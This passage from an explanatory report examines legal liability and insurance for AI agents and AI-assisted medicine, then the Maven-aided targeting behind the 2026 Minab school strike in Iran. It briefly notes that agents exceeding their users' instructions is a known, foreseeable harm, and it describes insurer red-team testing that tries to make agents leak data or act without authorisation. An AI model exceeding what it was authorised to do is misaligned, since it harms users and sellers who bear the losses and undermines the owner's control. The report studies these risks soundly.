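The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied that Bayern had misread the law. Many state laws dissolve such a company after 90 days without a member, and Scherer thought courts were unlikely to let an operating agreement override that rule. Other critics worried that Bayern might be right, because a company with no people behind it would leave nobody to imprison or shame. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would rule this out by barring AI systems from managing companies or owning property.

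Even if courts accepted such a company, victims might gain little from it, because limited liability lets them collect only what the company owns. If a program with $10,000 in its company's account caused a fire that did $2 million of damage, the victims would get at most half a cent per dollar lost. A legislature could require the company to buy insurance, but then an insurer would have to decide whether to trust the program.

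### When an agent's purchase binds its user

The law is fairly clear for simple purchases. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, allows programs to form a contract even if no person reviews their actions. The law treats the program as its user's tool, so if someone tells an agent to buy a particular printer for less than $200 and it does, the sale is binding.

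The outcome is less clear if the agent buys a $5,000 photocopier instead. If a human assistant did this, the seller could hold the employer to the sale only if the employer had given the seller reason to think the assistant had authority to make it. Otherwise, the seller could usually claim against the assistant. An AI agent cannot pay, so the loss has to fall on the user, the seller or the company that made the agent. Even a signed mandate does not settle which of them pays if the user's instructions were vague.

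A Singapore case shows how one court dealt with older software. In 2017, a trading firm's program sold the cryptocurrency ether for about 250 times its market price after a fault on the trading platform Quoine. Quoine cancelled the trades, but Singapore's highest court ruled in 2020 that the platform had no right to do so. To decide whether the firm had taken advantage of a known mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known and intended when writing the program. That question made sense for a program that followed fixed rules, but it is much harder to answer for a language model, because nobody wrote down in advance how the model should react to a strange price.

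Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. A company that has to honour a contract an employee signs would also have to honour one its AI makes. This would work well for a business that runs its own chatbot. It is harder to apply when a shopper uses one company's agent with another company's payment card, because the shopper and both companies could each claim that someone else deployed the agent. Schneier asks whether Visa will take responsibility if its planned shopping agents buy something the customer doesn't want.

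Blycha and colleagues argue that companies cannot excuse themselves by calling an agent's behaviour unpredictable. Enough incidents of agents exceeding their instructions have been published that this kind of harm is foreseeable, even if the details are not. Whether a company should be liable even when it took every reasonable precaution is an open question. Blycha and colleagues warn that such strict liability would discourage the use of agents if companies could not insure against it.

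### What insurers cover and exclude

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which pays if they injure a customer or damage somebody's property. These policies didn't mention AI in the past, so they might have covered harm from it without insurers intending that. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, has offered them clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. For other business policies, the insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader clause that excludes claims arising from almost any use of AI. These clauses are optional, but a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website may no longer be covered if the chatbot causes harm.

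Other insurers see a new market. In 2025, Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay if an AI tool performs much worse than it did when the insurer assessed it. For example, a policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent. A wrong answer alone would not trigger a payment, because the insurer already expected 5 per cent of the answers to be wrong.

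The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard for AI agents. Testers try to make an agent leak data, produce harmful output or take actions its owner has not authorised. They repeat the tests at least every three months, since a new model or a change in the agent's tools can introduce faults. An insurer that relies on these tests has a financial reason to make them demanding. But testers can find only the failures that they think to test for, or that happen often enough to appear during testing.

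Before the first patient signs up, Utah requires the companies in its trials to have malpractice insurance that explicitly covers the AI's decisions, or to show that they can pay claims themselves. Doctronic had already bought a policy by January 2026, when its trial became public. The policy holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

### Why shared faults are expensive to insure

Suppose 1,000 companies each use an AI agent, and each company has a 1 in 100 chance per year of a fault that costs $100,000. The average loss is $1,000 per company per year, so an insurer that covers all of them should expect claims of $1 million a year.

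If the faults are independent, about ten companies will have one in a typical year, and it is very unlikely that more than 20 will. But if all 1,000 companies use the same model, one bad update could cause a fault at all of them. Claims would still average $1 million a year, but there might be none for decades and then $100 million in a single year.

European insurers must have enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. The table shows how much this rule requires in each case. The premium covers average claims plus a return of 5 per cent a year for the investors who provide the money, but not the insurer's other costs.

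| How faults occur | Average claims per year | Money the insurer needs | Premium per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately at each company | $1 million | About $2 million | $1,100 |
| In ten models, each used by 100 companies | $1 million | $10 million | $1,500 |
| In one model used by all | $1 million | $100 million | $6,000 |

The same protection costs more than five times as much when customers share a model. The insurer could save most of that cost by spreading its customers over ten models, but only if the models fail independently, which is doubtful for models with similar training. Spreading customers out is also difficult because most want one of the few best models.

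Insurers also don't know the probabilities. If the chance of a shared fault were 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 100, the premium would be $10,000. Nobody can tell from a few years of claims which rate is right, especially when developers replace their models every few months. Insurers often respond by limiting their total payment for any one event. With a limit of $10 million, the 1,000 companies could afford the insurance, but each would get back only a tenth of its loss if the shared fault occurred.

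Doctronic carries the same kind of risk. A doctor who doesn't know about a dangerous drug interaction endangers only their own patients, while an AI that misses it may miss it for every patient who takes both drugs. Doctronic can also correct the mistake for all of them at once, if it finds out in time.

### Software as a product in Europe

In the European Union, people harmed by software are about to get stronger rights against the companies that make it. Member states must apply the new Product Liability Directive from 9 December 2026 to products that go on the market after that date. Lawyers disagreed about whether the previous directive, from 1985, covered software. The new one explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it comes in a machine, as a download or over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt unless somebody supplies it in the course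 of business.

A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. This is difficult with an AI system whose workings are secret or hard to understand, so a court can order the company to disclose evidence. If the case is still too complex to prove in full, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the injured person has shown to be likely.

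A manufacturer of ordinary goods can usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after the sale. A software company cannot use this defense if the defect came from its own update or from its failure to provide a necessary security update. Blycha and colleagues note that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. A company therefore cannot avoid liability just because its AI learned to behave dangerously after the sale.

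The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help a shopper whose agent bought the wrong concert tickets, or a company whose agent sent money to the wrong account. If an AI system sold in Europe recommended a dangerous dose, an injured patient could claim against its maker. The doctor's liability would still depend on national law. The directive does not require manufacturers to buy insurance, so a successful claim against a small start-up could go unpaid.

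### What a mistake costs

Doctronic charges $4 per renewal, which gives a sense of when liability would stop a service. If one renewal in 100,000 led to a successful claim for $500,000, claims would cost an average of $5 per renewal, more than the fee. At one in a million, they would cost 50 cents, which the company could probably afford. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 renewals without such a claim, but the first two stages of the original agreement covered 1,250 patients.

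Doctronic found an insurer anyway, perhaps because doctors would approve every renewal at first, which makes the risk similar to that of ordinary malpractice. So far, the doctors' reviews and the state's approval have held the service back more than liability has. The price of insurance may matter more in the third stage, when the insurer has to rely mostly on the AI.

Schneier expects liability to make some current uses of AI unprofitable, and he welcomes this where it forces companies to reduce errors. His main example is Google's search summaries, about 10 per cent of which contained mistakes in tests. He calculates that this would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second, but that figure is too high because it assumes every search produces a summary. Most of the mistakes are harmless, so Google's liability costs depend on how often one defames or injures somebody. The Canadian fiddler Ashley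 MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely called him a sex offender.

Liability can also help a new service spread. A pharmacy has more reason to accept an AI's prescription if a doctor and an insurer take responsibility for it, and a shopper has more reason to use an agent if somebody will refund its mistakes. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* calls the sale of such guarantees "Liability-as-a-Service".

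The evidence from Utah supports the view that companies can use AI despite liability once an insurer can price the risk. Insurers can do this best for mistakes that are small, frequent enough to measure and unlikely to happen everywhere at once. For rare failures that could affect every user of a model, insurance is likely to remain expensive or to cover only part of the loss. Large companies can still use AI by paying claims themselves, as Utah's rules allow, while smaller ones may have to keep a person in charge of each decision or do without insurance.

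## Choosing military targets in the 2026 Iran war

Doctronic needed a state agency's consent and malpractice insurance before its AI could renew a prescription, but the US military needed no such outside permission when it and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. President Trump gave the order, and software helped draw up the target list. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek analysis, reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. One was a primary school in the southern town of Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children.

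### From sensor data to a strike

The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation that relies heavily on unnamed officials, describes how a site becomes a target:

1. Intelligence analysts study satellite images and other data, and record in a database what each site is.
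2. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, including these records, into one picture for commanders and their staff.
3. Staff use Maven to draw up a list of proposed targets that fit the aims of the operation. This used to take hours. Before the attack on Iran, much of it took several minutes.
4. Imagery specialists, targeting officers and military lawyers review the proposals.
5. Commanders approve the targets, and crews launch the weapons.

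People still decide what a site is, review the proposals and approve the strikes. Maven mainly speeds up the work between identifying a site and reviewing a proposal, so reviewers receive more proposals in less time, but the records behind those proposals are no more accurate than before.

### The school in Minab

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on a Saturday morning, a school day in Iran. Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, which adds that nobody has made a final count.

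The building was once part of the neighbouring naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had been a school since 2016, according to a United Nations fact-finding mission cited in The Times of Israel's *UN mission*. Satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and brightly painted walls and a football pitch by 2018. The US record that still listed the site as military was therefore about ten years out of date.

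Some of the story rests on evidence that anyone can examine, and some on what officials told reporters anonymously.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Missiles hit a working primary school | Photographs, videos, satellite images and the UN mission's interviews |
| The missiles were American | Only the United States fires Tomahawks in this war; the US commander said in May that the military's inquiry had linked the strike to an American missile |
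| The school had been separate from the base for years | Satellite images |
| The target's coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data | Unnamed people briefed on the inquiry |
| An analyst noticed changes to the site in 2019 | Unnamed officials |
| Planners relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials |
| No civilian-protection specialist reviewed the site | Unnamed officials |

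The analyst reportedly recorded the changes in a system not connected to the main targeting database. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had also warned users that the information on the site was old, but that users had ignored the warnings. Yet according to the Los Angeles Times, some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag outdated information. Both accounts could be true if the warnings appeared in one system and the planners were looking at another.

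The Pentagon's findings could settle much of this, but it had not released them by 26 November, and there was no sign of them in early December. Officials say the report has been nearly complete for months. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), Bloomberg reported in October that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted to hold it back until after the midterm elections on 3 November. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and Trump said in July that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what happened.

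### How long a reviewer might have had

Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets or how long they took. As an illustration, suppose that all 1,000 targets went through one US process, that five people had to look at each target, and that everyone worked 12 hours a day. Each person's time per target is then

(number of reviewers × hours worked by each) ÷ (1,000 × 5)

| Reviewers | One day of review | Three days | One week |
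|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 minutes | 9 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 100 | 14 minutes | 43 minutes | 1 hour 41 minutes |
| 300 | 43 minutes | 2 hours 10 minutes | 5 hours |

The review could start before the 24 hours of strikes, and planners had probably studied many well-known bases long before. But officials told the press that the demand in the last days of February for an overwhelming attack had shortened the time for finalising targets.

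Extra reviewers do not help with a step that only one person may perform. If a single commander had to approve all 1,000 targets, there would be 43 seconds for each target in one 12-hour day, or five minutes each over a week of 12-hour days.

The only public staff figure is for the specialists who assess the danger to civilians. The Pentagon expanded this work after a 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians whom the military had misidentified. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. At half an hour per target, ten people could have assessed 1,000 targets in just over four days, while one person would have needed six weeks. Planners could skip the specialists' review because it was customary, not mandatory.

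It is unclear whether such a review would have saved the school. More time helps only if reviewers use evidence other than the record they are checking. Five people who read the same wrong entry will probably all approve the target, much as an AI checker tends to miss the errors of a similar model.

A useful check could have been quick, however. According to the UN mission, the school had murals, signs and playgrounds that were publicly visible before the attack. If comparing a site with a recent satellite image and searching for it online takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or about 12 hours each for 14 people. Many military sites are much harder to identify than this school, so the check would not catch every mistake. But because it would take so little time, a shortage of reviewers is a poor explanation for the failure to catch this one. The military could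 have done the check, but no rule prevented it from going ahead with the strike without one.

A more recent incident shows how delay can help. According to the Wattan News Agency's summary of O'Connor's article, CNN reported in September that AI-generated intelligence had misled the United States into believing that a Chinese cargo ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The military moved forces into position to compel an inspection, but discovered the mistake before any fighting. One source said the incident had almost started a war. Intercepting a ship takes time, and an inspection would have shown what it carried, so the military had chances to correct the mistake that it would not have had after a Tomahawk hit.

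### Whether the software was at fault

O'Connor cites press reports in which US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Former officials told him the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said operators have so little time to review the material that mistakes are inevitable.

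Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data's quality. If the record was wrong before it reached Maven, Palantir's denial may well be accurate. But a program that turns old records into a list of recommended targets can make those records look more reliable than they are. Some planners evidently thought Maven was checking the data, though the officials could not explain why.

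Since the strike, Palantir has reportedly added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that AI could have eased the shortage of checking that it helped to create. It does not prove that the earlier version was defective, since a customer may never have asked for such a check. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent such harm.

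Maven reportedly also ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike. No published account contradicts him about the human decision. But a human decision protects civilians only if the person deciding has the time and information to reject a bad target. An officer with 43 seconds and an outdated record would have hardly any reason to reject one, despite having the authority to do so.

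### Who can be held responsible

The laws of war prohibit attacks aimed at civilian buildings. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) notes that they also require an attacker to take all feasible precautions. These include checking that a target is military. A state is responsible for violations by its armed forces. Individuals can be prosecuted for war crimes, including commanders who order an unlawful attack or fail to prevent one they should have known about. Software cannot be prosecuted, so using it does not release the state or any individual from responsibility.

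An honest mistake is not necessarily a crime, but Oona Hathaway, a professor of law at Yale, said that the Minab strike might be a crime if the use of old data showed a reckless lack of care. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly, and that its failure to update the database and confirm the target "went beyond mere negligence". The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report.

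The mission made its finding about a country, but a prosecutor would have to prove what a particular person knew. That could be difficult when knowledge and authority are spread among many people. The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 may never have learned that the site was on a target list, and the commander who approved the strike may never have seen the analyst's note. A faster process leaves less time for the analyst's information to reach the commander.

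It is also unclear which court would hear the case. The UN mission cannot bring charges or try anyone. US military courts could try American personnel, but only if the government decided to prosecute. The United States does not belong to the International Criminal Court. That court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto, referred the case.

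Civil liability, which kept Doctronic and its insurer careful, hardly applies here. States are generally immune from lawsuits in other countries over what their armed forces do, and US law bars claims arising from wartime combat. In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Relatives sued the US government and the makers of the ship's air-defence system, but a US appeals court dismissed both sets of claims in 1992. Four years later, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability. The 1992 ruling would probably help Palantir if anyone sued it over Minab.

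Only political pressure remains. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its report, according to ABC News' *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report* (2026). *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes another attempt in July. Neither attempt had led to a published report by the end of November.

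### Whether the error needed AI

O'Connor compares Minab with the Vincennes, whose crew made its mistake without any AI. Investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. But that crew believed an enemy aircraft was approaching and had only minutes to decide, while the planners of the Minab strike chose a building, which is a fixed target.

The attack on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade is a closer match. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the embassy and killed three people. The planners meant to hit a Yugoslav military supply agency nearby. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that they had used a faulty method to locate the agency, that none of the databases for checking targets contained the embassy's correct location, and that no reviewer had caught either mistake. The embassy had moved to the site about three years earlier.

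So people can make this kind of error without AI, and in Minab the wrong record predated the rush to prepare the attack. AI probably increased the number of records people acted on before anyone had checked them. Suppose one record in 200 wrongly describes a civilian building as military. A list of 50 targets will probably contain no such error, but a list of 1,000 will contain about five. Lewis similarly warns that when AI copies existing military tasks, it can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

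Central Command might have hit the school even without Maven, since political leaders ordered strikes on so many targets and the site was next to a real naval base. With slower tools, however, the planners would have had to bring in more staff, ask for more time or attack fewer sites. More staff or more time would have given somebody another chance to notice the football pitch.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk comes after a strike, because a military that does not check the results cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a July CNN report that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the Minab strike. By then, US forces had been using Maven in the war for more than four months.

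### Faster strikes and the course of the war

The attackers had struck 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, an average of about 400 a day after the first day. In July, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, reportedly told the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. But Iran kept attacking US forces in the region, and in late November the Strait of Hormuz was still effectively closed to most oil tankers.

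Feldstein argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of the strikes with military success. Maven had removed a real limit, the hours staff needed to prepare a target list. But once most known targets were gone, preparing lists faster could add little, and the US government could not learn from any list which strikes, if any, would make Iran stop fighting.
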